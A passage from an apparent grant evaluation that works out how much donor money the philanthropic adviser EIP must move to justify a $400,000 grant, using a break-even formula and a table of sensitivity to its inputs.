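An adviser's results are easier to interpret with a break-even sum, the amount of other people's money the adviser must move to be worth the cost. This sum depends on the counterfactual share, which is the part of the money that would not have gone to the cause without the adviser, and on how much good each moved dollar does compared with a dollar the funder could have spent itself.

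Break-even money moved = cost ÷ (counterfactual share × relative value)

Suppose that a fifth of the money moved would not otherwise have gone to the cause, and that each moved dollar does half as much good as one of the funder's own. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates of EIP's performance. To break even, a $400,000 grant would have to move $400,000 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5), or $4 million. Only $800,000 of that would be new to the cause, and it would do as much good as $400,000 from the funder.

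The answer changes greatly with the inputs:

| Counterfactual share | Relative value | Break-even sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | $16 million |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | $4 million |
| 0.2 | 2 | $1 million |
| 0.2 | 5 | $400,000 |

The last two rows use Coefficient Giving's range for its own advice. It said it could typically recommend outside donors projects that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. EIP's donors might do less well, especially if they ignored its recommendations or came from mainstream foundations with other priorities. A full calculation would also subtract the good that a donor's money would have done in another cause.

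The cost is uncertain too. Open Philanthropy's $400,000 also paid for research and outreach, so if that work was useful, the advice alone shouldn't have to justify the full amount. But comparing all the money EIP moved with this one grant would make the grant look too effective, because other funders shared the cost. With the first set of inputs, EIP would have had to move about $7.3 million to justify its entire 2024 spending of $727,915.

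Putting all of John's $70 million into the formula would overstate the grant's value, at more than 17 times the $4 million needed. Of that total, $60 million belongs to work at Longview, which this grant did not pay for, and being responsible for a grant does not necessarily mean causing the donor to give. The remaining $10 million would be enough only if John moved at least $4 million of it while at EIP and the 2024 grant paid for that work, and neither condition has been established.
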